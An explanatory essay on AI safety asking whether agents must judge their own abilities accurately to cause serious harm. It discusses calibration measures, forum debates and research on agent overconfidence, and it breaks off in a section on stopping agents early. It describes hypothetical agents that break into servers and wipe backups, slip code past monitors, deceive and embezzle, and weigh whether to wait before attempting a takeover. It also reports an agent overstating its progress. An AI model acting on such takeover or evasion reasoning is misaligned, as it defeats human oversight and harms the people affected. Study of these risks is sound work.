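# Dangerous capability without self-knowledge: must AI agents judge their own abilities accurately to cause serious harm?

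## What it means for an agent to know its own abilities

AI risk researchers disagree about whether an AI agent must judge its own abilities accurately before it can cause serious harm. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction between them. It can be very good at some of those steps and still misjudge how good it is.

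Suppose a firm runs such an agent on its office network, and the agent begins breaking into servers that nobody asked it to touch. Its real chance of getting into any one server is about three in ten, but it estimates nine in ten, so it tries all ten servers. Seven attempts fail and set off alarms. An administrator shuts the agent down before lunch, but by then it has wiped the backups on the other three servers. Some people conclude from the alarms that an agent so wrong about its abilities will give itself away before it does much damage, while others point to the wiped backups as evidence that it can do serious damage before anyone stops it.

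### Four things that come apart

Ability is whether the agent can do a task. Developers and outside bodies estimate it with tests called capability evaluations, and the results depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. Self-assessment is the agent's own estimate, before or during a task, of whether it will succeed. Situational awareness is the agent's knowledge of what it is and where it is, for example that it is a language model and that the server it is connected to belongs to a real company and is not part of a test. Long-horizon planning is the agent carrying out its own plan over many steps that depend on each other.

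An agent can have any one of these and lack the rest. A model may write a working exploit for a piece of software in a single reply, with no idea whether the exploit will work, whether the software runs in a classroom exercise or a bank, or what to do next. An agent that gives itself a 2% chance on each of fifty tasks, and solves one, knows its abilities about as well as anyone could ask and has hardly any. A model may work out from odd file names that it is in a test, then fail the test. And an agent may follow a forty-step plan for three days without losing the thread, only to deliver a program that does not run. (The usual yardstick for long tasks, the time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It measures ability at long jobs that somebody else has set, which is not quite the same as planning.)

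Some dangerous acts require several of the four at once. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, call accurate self-assessment "self-awareness of capability" and distinguish it from situational awareness. They imagine an AI that wants to slip harmful code past the monitors watching its work. It has to know about the monitors, which is situational awareness. It also has to know whether it can write code they will miss, which it could not learn from even a perfect description of the monitors.

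Good self-assessment does not require introspection either. Introspection means learning about one's own states without inferring them from outside evidence, and whether models can do it is a separate experimental question. A model could predict its own success rate well from published test results. Barkan, Black and Sourbut point out that future models' training data will probably include research showing that models are overconfident, and that this might help those models temper their estimates.

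A probability stated by a model is a self-report, which is any statement a model makes about its own abilities, beliefs, reasons or past actions. The stated probability might differ from whatever guides the model's choices.

### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

Suppose an agent attempts n tasks. Let pᵢ be the probability it assigns to succeeding at task i, and let yᵢ be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

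Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Of all the tasks to which a perfectly calibrated agent gives 70%, it solves 70%, and the same holds at every other value:

P(y = 1 | stated probability = p) = p

Overconfidence is the predicted success rate minus the actual success rate, when the result is positive:

overconfidence = (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n − (y₁ + … + yₙ)/n

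Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together. A commenter on *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts on the forum LessWrong, rightly complains that people often say "overconfident" when they only mean "incorrect". If an agent gives itself a 90% chance of success and fails, that is little evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated agent would fail one time in ten at that confidence.

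Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the tasks one can do than to the tasks one cannot. Researchers measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simpler reading than its name suggests. Pick one solved task and one failed task at random. AUROC is the chance that the solved task had the higher estimate, with a tie counting as half:

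AUROC = P(p of solved > p of failed) + ½ · P(p of solved = p of failed)

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Now suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. Beforehand, it estimates a 90% chance of success on each of eight tasks and 60% on each of the other two. It solves five, all from the group it rated at 90%.

| Stated probability | Tasks | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 5 | 3 |
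| 60% | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The mean prediction is (8 × 90 + 2 × 60)/10 = 84%. The agent solved 50%, so its overconfidence is 34 percentage points. AUROC compares each of the five solved tasks with each of the five failed ones, which makes 25 pairs. The failed task had the lower estimate in ten pairs. In the other fifteen, both tasks had estimates of 90%, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (10 + 7.5)/25 = 0.70.

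The agent is badly overconfident, yet its estimates carry real information about which tasks are beyond it. Both can be true because overconfidence depends on the level of the estimates, while AUROC depends only on their order. Subtracting 34 points from every estimate would lower them to 56% and 26%, which would eliminate the overconfidence but leave the AUROC at 0.70. An agent that estimated 50% for all ten tasks would be perfectly calibrated over the set, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because it could not tell one task from another. Language models tend to be more like the first agent. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, the paper that followed their forum post, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could do from those they couldn't.

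The two measures are not fully independent in practice. When nearly all of an agent's estimates are close to 100%, they differ too little for their order to show much. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found this problem in one model, Gemini 3 Pro, whose estimates before starting work averaged 99% (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*).

Papers in this literature also often report two scores, expected calibration error and the Brier score. Expected calibration error sorts predictions into groups by stated probability, takes the gap between stated and actual success in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For the ten tasks it is 34 points, the same as the overconfidence, because the agent is overconfident in both groups. The Brier score is the average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)², and lower is better. The agent above scores 0.32. The agent that says 50% for every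 task gets a better score, 0.25, without knowing which tasks it can do, so a single score can hide whether an agent has that knowledge.

The difference matters for harm because overconfidence is much easier to repair than a lack of discrimination. Suppose the agent earns a dollar for each success and loses one for each failure, so that a task is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 50%. Using its own estimates, the agent tries all ten tasks and breaks even. With the 34-point correction, it skips the two tasks at 26%, tries the other eight, and finishes two dollars ahead. The agent need not make the correction itself, since, as Barkan, Black and Sourbut note, a human user with data on a model's past predictions could set the threshold for it. An agent with no discrimination can't be corrected so easily, because shifting its estimates up or down would not separate the tasks it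 can do from the ones it cannot.

### Before, during and after a task

An agent's estimate of its abilities also depends on when it is asked. Kaddour and colleagues define the estimate as the probability that an agent built on a given model succeeds at a task, given the information available at the time. Before the task, that information is the task description and the existing code, which the estimating agent may read but not run. During the task it also includes the work so far, and afterwards the finished solution. In their experiments, one agent does the work and another built on the same model gives the estimate, so the "self" being judged is the model, not the particular run.

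An agent can use an estimate made in advance to decide whether to begin a task. This kind of estimate matters most when a failed attempt would itself have bad consequences. In an example from Barkan and colleagues, an agent is instructed to carry out a cyberattack, and a failed action can lead to detection, so an agent that can foresee its failures is more useful to the attacker. Recognising the failure after detection helps little. Advance estimates are also hard to collect, because a model that reasons at length before it answers can solve a short task in that hidden reasoning before giving its "prediction". For single-step tasks, Barkan and colleagues therefore used models without such reasoning or set the reasoning allowance to zero.

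An agent's estimate of how well it is doing during a task bears on whether it should continue, change course or ask for help. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research problems, one agent wrote late in a very long run that its pipeline was "in strong state". Its average score was then about 17, while the baseline method it was supposed to improve scored 3,395. The agent made its optimistic remarks after changes to the code or the launch of a new job, without first running the basic comparisons that would have corrected them. This is one transcript, but *ResearchGym* reports subtler versions of the problem in many runs.

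An estimate made after the task is a judgement of finished work, and it helps people decide whether to rely on the result. Whether an agent judges better when it has more to look at varies by model. A finding about estimates made at one stage does not carry over to the other stages, and much of the older research on whether models "know what they know" concerned answers they had already given.

### Serious harm and takeover

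People who disagree about flawed agents often have different outcomes in mind. Serious harm is large damage to people, systems or institutions, whether or not the agent gains lasting power. Takeover, in which an AI gains control that people cannot reverse, is a much narrower outcome and harder to achieve. The agent on the office network did not come close to takeover, but it may have done serious harm, depending on what was in those backups.

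Misjudged odds matter less when a harm needs only one success among many tries than when it needs every attempt to succeed. Suppose an agent makes ten independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Some kinds of harm need only one success, but a bid for lasting control looks more like the second calculation, because many things have to go right and people can respond to each one that goes wrong. Real attempts are not independent, since an alarm at the first server an agent tries may end the run before it reaches the second. Anyone who expects flawed agents to expose themselves early is relying on this dependence between attempts.

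The question first arose in discussions of AI takeover. In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, Kokotajlo (2020) asked which events might make people much more worried about existential risk from AI. He doubted that a failed takeover attempt would be among them, because he saw only a narrow range of ability between an AI too weak to frighten anyone and one too strong to fail. His reasoning already involved self-knowledge, since he thought an AI in that range would probably realise this and wait. Hubinger, in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, also thought a warning shot from deceptive AI systems unlikely, because similar systems could wait and then act together. A commenter on that post listed knowing whether one is currently capable of taking over the world as a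 separate competence, and reasoned that if this and skill at deception come early, no AI will make the attempt until it is likely to win.

Much of that exchange was about what should count as a warning shot rather than about AI. One side imagined an AI that deceives a chief executive into handing over the company's money. The other replied that people would recover the money or shut the system down, unless the AI had already used the money to put a copy of itself out of reach, in which case the theft would be a step toward something larger. One participant in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity* had assumed that a warning shot must involve a death or the loss of millions of dollars, while another would accept a laboratory finding that brought experts to agreement. The first moved partway toward the second's definition and revised the probability of warning shots accordingly.

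Later writers put more weight on how uneven AI abilities had proved. The blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, argued that among many hostile AIs the most overconfident would strike first and fail. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that the old assumption of no warning is weaker than it used to be. These arguments were about hypothetical systems, but from 2025 researchers began to measure whether existing agents can predict their own success.

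There are three positions on whether an agent must judge its own abilities accurately to cause serious harm. The first is that an agent capable of the gravest damage would have had to learn its own limits while becoming that capable, and that agents which have not learned them will fail early and visibly. The second is that an agent can do serious harm while misjudging itself, because its abilities are uneven and enough of its attempts will succeed. The third is that the answer depends on the scenario. Accurate self-assessment adds a good deal to the danger where a failed attempt would end the agent's chance, as in evading monitors, and much less where failure has little consequence.

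## The case that a dangerous agent must know its limits

People who think a dangerous agent must know its limits can accept that AI agents misjudge their own abilities today, but they doubt that an agent could keep doing so and still become able to take over the world. The oldest version of their case is that nobody will ever see an AI try to take over and fail.

### The narrow band

In 2020, Kokotajlo counted an event as a warning shot only if it changed the minds of more than half of the relevant people who were sceptical or dismissive of existential risk from AI. His example was an AI about as clever as a very smart human politician, which escapes and tries to take over the world but gets only as far as North Korea before people stop it. He did not find this plausible because he thought that the range between too weak and too strong was narrow, and that an AI within it was likely to wait.

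The argument depends mostly on AIs waiting until they can win. Nobody knows how wide the band is or how fast AIs will cross it, but the width hardly matters if every AI inside it knows that it would lose and therefore waits. The commenter on *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* who treated knowledge of one's own chances as a separate competence was defending Hubinger against another participant's charge that he assumed a sudden jump in ability. The commenter replied that no jump is needed as long as skill at takeover develops last, and compared the situation to a mutiny. Sailors who mean to seize a ship keep quiet until enough of the crew has turned against the captain, so morale can fall slowly without any small mutinies to warn him.

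A simple comparison shows how much depends on the AI's estimate of its chances. Let p be its chance of success if it acts now, p′ its chance if it waits until it is stronger, and q the chance that it will still have the opportunity by then, since its developer might replace it or discover its plans. An AI that cares only about eventual success does better to wait when

q · p′ > p

Suppose p is 5% and p′ is 80%. Waiting is better unless q is below about 6%. But if the AI wrongly believes that p is 90%, no value of q makes waiting look better, so it acts at once.

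An AI that knows its odds are poor may still not wait. Kokotajlo gave about a 5% probability to a scenario in which an AI has little to gain from waiting, knows it has only a 1% chance of success, and tries anyway. An AI that cares only about the next hour would also have no reason to wait. Hubinger thought the pressure to act early would be weaker among similar AIs, because an AI loses little when its replacement shares its goals.

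The similarity of AIs also affects how likely they are to all wait. Suppose there are fifty AIs in the band, and each has a 95% chance of judging correctly that it should wait. If their errors are independent, the chance that all fifty wait is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Titotal had this problem in mind when arguing that the most overconfident AI would strike first. But fifty copies of one model would tend to make the same judgement, right or wrong, so the chance that all fifty wait could be much closer to 95%. Hubinger expected AIs to be alike in this way. His main critic in the thread expected further training for different jobs to make them differ.

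The band is also much wider for harms short of takeover. One person who replied to Kokotajlo asked whether he thought the same was true of humans, and found the narrow band plausible if the AI had to take over a country but not if it only had to kill many people. Another imagined a dangerous AI with almost no situational awareness, which does not understand that it runs on a physical machine. It gets out of hand, does a lot of damage, and then destroys its own data centre without realising that this will shut it down. This commenter thought it unlikely, at 2% to 10%, that such a case would both happen and serve as a warning shot.

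In the *Homogeneity* thread, Hubinger's critic gave a 60% chance to major deliberate harm, such as an AI blowing up a building and hiding the plan from its own users, but only 20% to a failed takeover attempt. Both figures assume that progress is gradual and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AIs capable of that much damage are doing a significant amount of work. These are one person's guesses, and he explained the 20% mostly as reluctance to rule anything out. On these estimates, he largely agrees with Kokotajlo about takeover but still expects AIs to do serious harm.

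### Superintelligence and clumsy mistakes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt frontier AI development, make the most confident claim about the upper edge of the band. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website (2025), they write that an AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity is "not the sort of AI that makes clumsy mistakes" and would not leave people a last-second chance to shut it down. They also doubt that the danger will grow in visible steps. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence will not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being hominids did not travel a tenth of the way to the moon.

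A superintelligence would judge its own abilities well almost by definition, because it is an AI far better than people at intellectual work in general, and judging one's own chances is intellectual work. Comments in *Tim Hua's Shortform* call the relevant standard "epistemic efficiency": an agent is efficient relative to you, in some domain, if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. An AI that meets this standard when judging its own abilities is not overconfident in any way that people could have predicted.

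A calibrated agent could still lose, since it fails one time in twenty when it gives itself a 95% chance. To conclude that a rogue superintelligence would never fail, Yudkowsky and Soares need a belief about its power as well as its judgement. They think that once it exists, humanity has essentially already lost. Someone who thought people could still put up a fight might agree with them about its self-knowledge but expect it to fail occasionally.

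The claim in If Anyone Builds It is also not about serious harm in general. The same passage allows for disasters caused by much dumber AIs, and one of its examples is a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon that decimates the population. That AI needs no view of its own abilities, because the terrorist can decide what to attempt. The book therefore doesn't support the view that an agent with poor self-knowledge is safe.

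### Gillen's argument from correctability

Jeremy Gillen's argument is about AIs that fall between the agent on the office network and a superintelligence. Hua had written that overconfidence in the first very powerful AIs was an existential problem in its own right. Gillen replied in the same thread that a scary agent would notice its overconfidence "after some small number of experiences" and work out how to correct for it. When Hua suggested that this was reasoning about the limits of intelligence, Gillen answered that he meant AIs of roughly human level that operate much as today's do. He was referring to general overconfidence, the kind that affects all of an agent's estimates, and he allowed that other, more stable errors of judgement were worth studying.

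His argument has four premises:

1. Endangering the whole world takes a great deal of ability, and for an AI near human level the only plausible way to do it is to build a superintelligence.
2. Building one takes many decisions about what to work on, and a lot of learning from evidence and mistakes.
3. General overconfidence is easy to notice.
4. It is also extremely easy to correct.

Gillen concludes that an agent able to build a superintelligence is very unlikely to be overconfident in all areas.

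**Must the agent be able to build a superintelligence?** Hua thought that the first AI smart enough to cause a catastrophe would not need to be that smart. The commenter faul_sname listed significant biological engineering and managing a globally important infrastructure project alongside building a more capable successor. If an agent could cause a catastrophe in one of those ways while learning less along the way, Gillen's argument would not apply to it. Another commenter agreed with Gillen that AIs capable of takeover could probably handle their own overconfidence, but added that earlier, weaker AIs might strongly shape the situation in which the capable ones appear.

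Gillen replied to the focus on early AIs by arguing that solving a problem in the first AI smart enough to be dangerous does not help much. His reason was that others with different strengths and weaknesses will exist at the same time or soon after, and more capable ones will follow. That may be a good reason to spend research time elsewhere, but it does not make the first AI less dangerous.

**Do tasks with many decisions filter out overconfident agents?** Gillen grants that a systematically overconfident agent can succeed at difficult tasks, but he finds this more surprising the more subtasks it succeeds at. As an invented example, suppose a project takes 100 decisions, and one bad decision ruins it. A calibrated agent gets each decision right 99% of the time and an overconfident one 95% of the time. The calibrated agent finishes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, and the overconfident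 one with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%, so the calibrated agent is about 62 times as likely to finish. Even if overconfident agents were nine times as common at the start, they would produce only about one in eight finished projects.

The result is very different if each agent gets one independent second attempt at every decision it gets wrong. The calibrated agent then finishes 99% of the time and the overconfident one 78% of the time, so success is hardly any evidence of calibration. Research usually allows second attempts. Gillen likewise expects overconfidence to slow an AI down by making it invest too much in paths that will not work out, "over and over again", but he accepts that such an AI might still succeed, depending on how overconfident it is. An AI that can run cheaply for a long time may be able to tolerate the delay.

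However, second attempts give the agent a record of its failures, which it needs in order to learn. So Gillen's conclusion depends more on overconfident agents noticing how often they fail than on their failing.

General overconfidence is easy to notice on tasks with quick and clear results, because failures add up fast. Suppose an agent gives itself a 90% chance of success on each of ten tasks and fails five. A calibrated agent would fail five or more in only about one in 600 such sets. Gillen's "small number of experiences" is about right for errors of this size.

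It does not hold for small errors about rare events. Suppose an agent believes that a kind of action is safe 99.9% of the time when the true figure is 99%. It has a 37% chance of taking the action 100 times without a failure, and the first failure could be disastrous. Hua raised the related worry that a model might be well calibrated on tasks where success is easy to verify but overconfident on tasks where it is hard to verify.

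Noticing also requires that the agent keep what it has learned. Gillen said that his disagreement with Hua came partly from this point. He thinks current language models lack online learning (learning that continues while a system is in use), and today's overconfidence seems to him a much worse guide to a future AI that has it. His argument is therefore a prediction about how dangerous agents will work, and it is weaker for an agent that starts each job with no memory of the last. Researchers can test whether present models lower their estimates after a failure.

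**Is overconfidence easy to correct?** faul_sname expected the first such agents to notice their overconfidence, but not necessarily to be able to fix it without getting worse at other things. He observed that the most successful people are mostly not the best calibrated, because calibration is only one useful trait and effort spent on others may help more. Gillen answered that selection probably explains the pattern among people, and that an agent can improve its calibration without giving up other abilities, because it can lower whatever confidence it would otherwise have had as it goes.

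Gillen seems to be right about stated probabilities. The agent with the ten tasks in the previous section could remove its overconfidence by subtracting 34 points from its estimates. But this correction makes the agent safer only if it changes what the agent does, and a model that learns to write "56%" where it used to write "90%" may go on attempting the same things.

Training may also make a model overconfident. Several people in the thread mentioned the possibility that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, does this when it rewards the whole attempt without separating good steps from bad ones. The model may then become very confident that its actions are always right. Gillen suggested that systematic overconfidence is unlikely from the start because it is such a specific kind of incompetence, but even a specific flaw can be common if training encourages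 it. Hua also doubted that developers would fix overconfidence just because they could, and pointed to embarrassing behaviour in xAI's chatbot Grok that remained even though it looked easier to fix. Gillen replied that he mainly meant the AI would correct itself, as a person would when it was worth the effort.

### Errors that stay in one domain

faul_sname's most detailed objection begins by granting that an agent can correct itself on any particular class of questions. One of his examples is a doctor's question: given a patient with crushing chest pain that spreads to the left arm, how likely is a blood test to show raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases? The agent could collect past cases, test its own predictions against them, find where it tends to be wrong, and build a correction that it applies to every new estimate. That takes data, an eye for patterns in the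 data, and a decision to bother. He expects the first dangerous agents to fall short of people in three kinds of case.

One case is where the truth is harder for the agent to find out than for a person, for instance because checking the answer requires visual and spatial reasoning, which the agent does poorly. Another is where the agent needs many more examples than people do to see a pattern. A person can look at an animated heat map and quickly spot the region where predictions go wrong, while an agent may never pick that region out as a category. The last is where the agent could have calibrated itself but never made the effort. He thinks this will be true of most domains, and that it will mostly go unnoticed until the world changes and a question the agent had given little thought to bears on many others.

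Gillen agreed that a barely dangerous agent might do worse than people in some domains. He argued that this had little to do with general overconfidence, because an agent can detect that through many kinds of experiment, including any in a domain with plenty of data. He expected poor predictions where data are scarce. He also objected to faul_sname's framing of the dispute, saying that nobody was claiming dangerous agents would learn optimally from their mistakes, only that they would learn about as well as a person, who can correct a simple error after making it several times.

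faul_sname accepted that this was the disagreement and gave a number. He put "maybe 30%" on the first AIs capable of such things needing far more examples than people do, and therefore being much worse at learning from mistakes. Gillen did not offer a rival figure, but his argument needs the chance to be low. Neither had data on the agents in question, which did not exist.

The two sides are closer on errors confined to one domain than the tone of the thread suggests, and here the argument is less reassuring than it first seems. An agent could be well calibrated about whether its code will run, because it finds out thousands of times a day, but badly overconfident about whether it can make a superintelligence safe, because it has never built one. Gillen called overconfidence limited to hard-to-verify tasks "not totally implausible", though he found it odd to expect from a good researcher,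 since most research depends on generalising well from little data. An agent that had learned to distrust its first guesses about experiments might also distrust its first guess about safety. Neither side settled whether that habit would carry over to a question on which the agent had never had feedback.

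## The case that an agent can do serious harm without knowing its limits

An agent's estimate of its own chances does not change what its commands do. If the agent on the office network deletes a backup, the loss depends on what the backup held and whether the firm has another copy, not on whether the agent gave itself a 90% or a 10% chance of getting that far. The estimate does affect which actions the agent tries, so overconfidence can lead to more harm. An agent that knew it would fail seven times in ten, and that each failure would set off an alarm, might have left the servers alone.

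Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?* calls something that aims for the wrong states of the world "much more dangerous" than something that only does incidental or accidental damage. That seems right, since an AI with such an aim can look for another route when people block the first. But the comparison is about goals, and an AI may overrate its abilities whatever its goals are. Even an AI with good goals may cause a disaster because it overrates itself.

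### The minimal viable scary agent

In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, faul_sname calls the least capable AI that could do great harm the "minimal viable scary agent". It needs the abilities the harm requires, such as skill at biological engineering, but it need not be better than people at everything. He argues that anyone who expects a strong first-mover advantage should care more about what this agent looks like than about AIs at the limit of ability. This agent may judge risk poorly. He already sees poor risk judgement in current models, and he expects the danger to grow as they become more capable and more widely used.

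He also described the kind of argument that would change his mind. It would have to show that agents get better at avoiding severe unintended consequences faster than they become able to cause them. This is a demanding condition. Let N be the number of consequential actions that agents take in a year, e the share of those actions that they wrongly judge to be safe, and D the average damage from such a mistake:

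expected damage per year = N · e · D

If the next generation of agents takes ten times as many of these actions, and each mistake does five times as much damage, the error rate must fall by a factor of 50, say from 1% to 0.02%, to keep the expected damage the same. Gillen argues that agents learn from their mistakes, which is a reason to expect the rate to fall. But at 0.02% an agent makes only one such mistake in 5,000 actions, so it has few to learn from, and each one does five times as much damage as before.

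Gillen agreed that the minimal viable scary agent is scary, that it would not have to be superhuman at everything, and that the risks from the first such agents deserve some investment. He objected to the prediction that it would have one particular, simple flaw, because nobody can say in advance what strengths and weaknesses future AIs will have. His objection does not undermine the general argument, which only requires that the agent have some serious weakness in judgement. But it is hard to know what to invest in without knowing which weakness to expect.

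People are the obvious example of dangerous ability combined with bad judgement. One commenter in the thread thought the main existential risk today comes from humans who are capable enough to build AI but too overconfident to see that they shouldn't. The commenter who had complained about loose use of "overconfident" replied that these were ordinary mistakes, but agreed that people's irrationality, whatever its exact pattern, clearly coexists with enough competence to cause a catastrophe, and that AIs might share it. The example will not persuade anyone who thinks building AI is a good idea.

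Uneven ability can also be a reason for optimism. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that a model which is very good in some domains and weak in others might overestimate itself in unfamiliar situations or misunderstand an important constraint, and that its failure could serve as a warning. But a partial failure is only a warning if the agent does little damage before it reaches the part it is bad at.

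### Overconfidence without hostile goals

Hua mostly expects that the first very powerful AIs won't be misaligned, meaning that their goals won't conflict with what people want. But he fears that they will still build a superintelligence or design new institutions that seem safe and turn out to be disastrous. After much criticism, he narrowed his claim to say that people will probably use early powerful AIs to build a superintelligence, and that those AIs may not realize they don't know how to make it safe.

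A company might ask its best model for a way to keep a much more capable successor under control. The model proposes a method and tries it on weaker systems, where it works. It reports that it is 95% confident in the method, and the company's researchers go ahead, although they cannot fully check the reasoning. If the method fails only on systems more capable than any the model could test, nobody will see it fail until the successor is running.

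Hua thinks the usual safeguards would not help much. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, might expose a model that knows the truth and says something else. But an overconfident model believes what it tells people, so researchers might find nothing hidden. He also sees no obvious use for control methods, which limit the damage an untrustworthy AI can do. One commenter expected evaluations to reveal the problem before an AI took catastrophic actions. Another replied that overconfidence caused by reinforcement learning had been too subtle for existing evaluations to catch, and could easily carry over into high-stakes safety research.

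Hua considered using forecasting as a test or as training, since forecasts can eventually be checked. He worried that there would be too little data, and that a good forecaster might not be well calibrated about its own work. A commenter replied that data are plentiful, since a model could forecast how a patient's illness will progress, whether a clinical trial will finish, or whether a code change will make tests fail. That answers the worry about quantity, but these forecasts have little in common with judging whether a superintelligence is safe.

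People could also share the blame for such a disaster. One commenter expected that AIs would eventually become more cautious than humanity, but that the humans in charge would insist on more reckless plans. Another imagined a company that refuses to slow down when its well-calibrated AI concludes it cannot safely go on, and retrains the AI until it complies. Hua granted this but thought an overconfident AI would be worse. He hopes a well-calibrated AI would say it needs more time to solve the problem and help bring about a slowdown. If he is right, accurate self-assessment makes a well-meaning AI safer.

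Hua's scenario does require an unlucky mixture of abilities. The AI must be good enough at safety research for people to trust it, but not good enough to get the answer right or notice that it is wrong. A participant in the discussion of *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considered a luckier mixture, in which an AI does very good safety research but could not take over the world if it tried. The participant was sceptical, but gave this at least a 10% chance. Hua's AI would be easier to build, because its research only has to look good.

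### Which AI moves first

An AI with hostile goals might also act too early. Bayesian Investor's *Will an Overconfident AGI Mistakenly Expect to Conquer the World?* (2023) argues that the first AI to make a serious attempt at takeover may well be one that overrates itself. The post assumes that AI progress is at most five times as fast as it has been recently, that the leading AIs differ from each other at least as much as they do now, and that they are not much more risk-averse than people. If so, they should also differ in how well they judge their own abilities. Some AI will then believe it can take over the world before any AI actually can, and it will try if its goals are bad enough.

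Bayesian Investor compares this AI to a child with an IQ of 200 and unusual access to resources. It would beat Google or the US government at tasks where it gets decent feedback, such as manipulating public opinion. It would probably be worse at fighting a war, which requires an understanding of causes that is hard to test beforehand. Without direct evidence, it might rely on something like Yudkowsky's claims about how easily a superintelligence could build advanced nanotechnology.

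The danger grows with the number of AIs. Suppose each of n AIs has a probability p of misjudging its chances badly enough to make an attempt, and their errors are independent. Then:

P(at least one attempt) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Number of AIs | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 5% |

These figures assume that each AI misjudges its abilities independently of the others. If the 500 AIs are copies of one model and all make the same judgement, they count as a single AI, and the chance of an attempt is 1%. If they are copies of ten different models, it is about 10%. The probability p also has to include everything else an attempt requires, such as hostile goals and the opportunity to act. If only one AI in ten meets those conditions, a 1% chance of misjudgement becomes a 0.1% chance of an attempt.

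One commenter on the post doubted that the selection effect would be strong, because training favours AIs with better judgement. For example, a badly calibrated AI might lose a lot of money on the stock market, and developers would replace it. On the table's figures, training would have to reduce the rate of misjudgement from 1% to 0.01% before 500 AIs were as safe as five. According to the post, AIs will probably be well calibrated on predictions they can easily test, but there is no reason to expect this of an early AI dealing with people in entirely new ways. An AI that trades stocks can learn from its results every day, but it would have no chance to practise taking over the world.

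Removing general overconfidence would not solve the problem either. Suppose the AIs all have the same true chance of success, and each one's estimate is off by a random amount that averages zero across the group. If the errors are normally distributed, the most optimistic of five AIs is on average about 1.2 standard deviations too high, and the most optimistic of 500 is about 3.0 too high. The AI most likely to act is therefore overconfident even though the group on average is not. That AI could protect itself by moving an unusually high estimate back toward the average. Lowering its confidence across the board, the simple correction Gillen had in mind, would leave the most optimistic AI as far above the others as before.

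Competition might also lead an AI to act before its judgement has matured. Bayesian Investor accepts that an AI would become better calibrated than people if it took enough time, but points out that the AI might fear that a rival with different goals would act first. Even an AI that knew its odds were poor could act for that reason.

The post puts the chance of this kind of scenario above 10% if the post's assumptions hold, which the author admits is a gut estimate. A failed takeover attempt could still be terrible. In the mildest outcome the post lists, people shut the AI down and take the warning seriously. In others, humanity loses a century of progress, or so many people die that another primate species builds the next such AI, or nothing on Earth survives. The AI itself may stop running because it cannot maintain the technology it depends on.

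### An agent that does not model itself

An agent might not take account of itself at all. In one reply to Kokotajlo, for example, an AI destroys its own data centre. The reply drew on the study of embedded agency, which concerns agents that are part of the world they act on. Such an agent has to recognise its own machine to avoid, for instance, dropping a big rock on it. An AI that lacked this understanding would also see no reason to back itself up.

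The same reply described an AI that wants only to wirehead, that is, to seize control of its own reward signal. Its operators put barriers in the way. The AI violently takes whatever resources it needs to break through them, then sits around doing nothing. The writer suggested that AIs built without a good theory might tend to have "safety valves" of this sort, but would not bet the future of humanity on it.

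If an AI disables itself by mistake, that limits how long the harm lasts, but not how bad it is in the meantime. Kokotajlo objected that the AI might disable itself before it did anything very frightening, but the argument doesn't settle which would happen first. Such complete ignorance also seems less likely in a language model, which has read a great deal about computers and data centres. It would more plausibly fail to connect that general knowledge with the particular machine in front of it.

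### Harm short of takeover

An AI might be able to kill many people long before it could take over a country. Someone who made this point in reply to Kokotajlo expected AIs to fail on a large scale in ways that look malicious, and then to cover it up. AI employees would embezzle money, AI assistants would threaten and manipulate their users, and AI soldiers would desert. Such events would be rare, with an occasional high-profile case.

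Kokotajlo did not really dispute this. He wrote that many humans are able and willing to do evil things but very few could come close to taking over the world, and that the same would be true of AIs. He only doubted that embezzlement would persuade enough sceptics to count as a warning shot. Hubinger's critic in the *Homogeneity* thread put the chance of a failed takeover attempt at 20% and, on the same assumptions, the chance of crimes such as an AI running a Ponzi scheme at 90%.

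The gap is so large because takeover needs many more abilities. In the discussion of *The bullseye framework*, an Effective Altruism Forum post arguing against AI doom, one participant argued that to conquer the world, an AI would have to be close to the best at many things, including engineering, running large organisations, and researching powerful new technologies. Another pointed out that these abilities overlap heavily with those needed to run a multinational corporation, which people will probably want AIs to do. Even if the first participant is right about takeover, an AI needs very few of those abilities to embezzle money.

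The person who predicted embezzlement also thought things could get worse if people gradually eliminated all the visible failures, because the only failures left would be those of AIs patient enough to wait. Bayesian Investor expects the most overconfident AI to attempt takeover first, but after enough rounds of correction, the remaining AIs could be those that best judge when to act.

### Stopping an agent at its first visible error

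The case so far is weakest if people can stop an agent at its first visible mistake. On the office network, each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and every failure sets off an alarm. If the first alarm ends the run, the agent gets into about 0.43 servers on average (0.3/0.7) instead of three. A plan that needs ten successes in a row is almost certain to fail.

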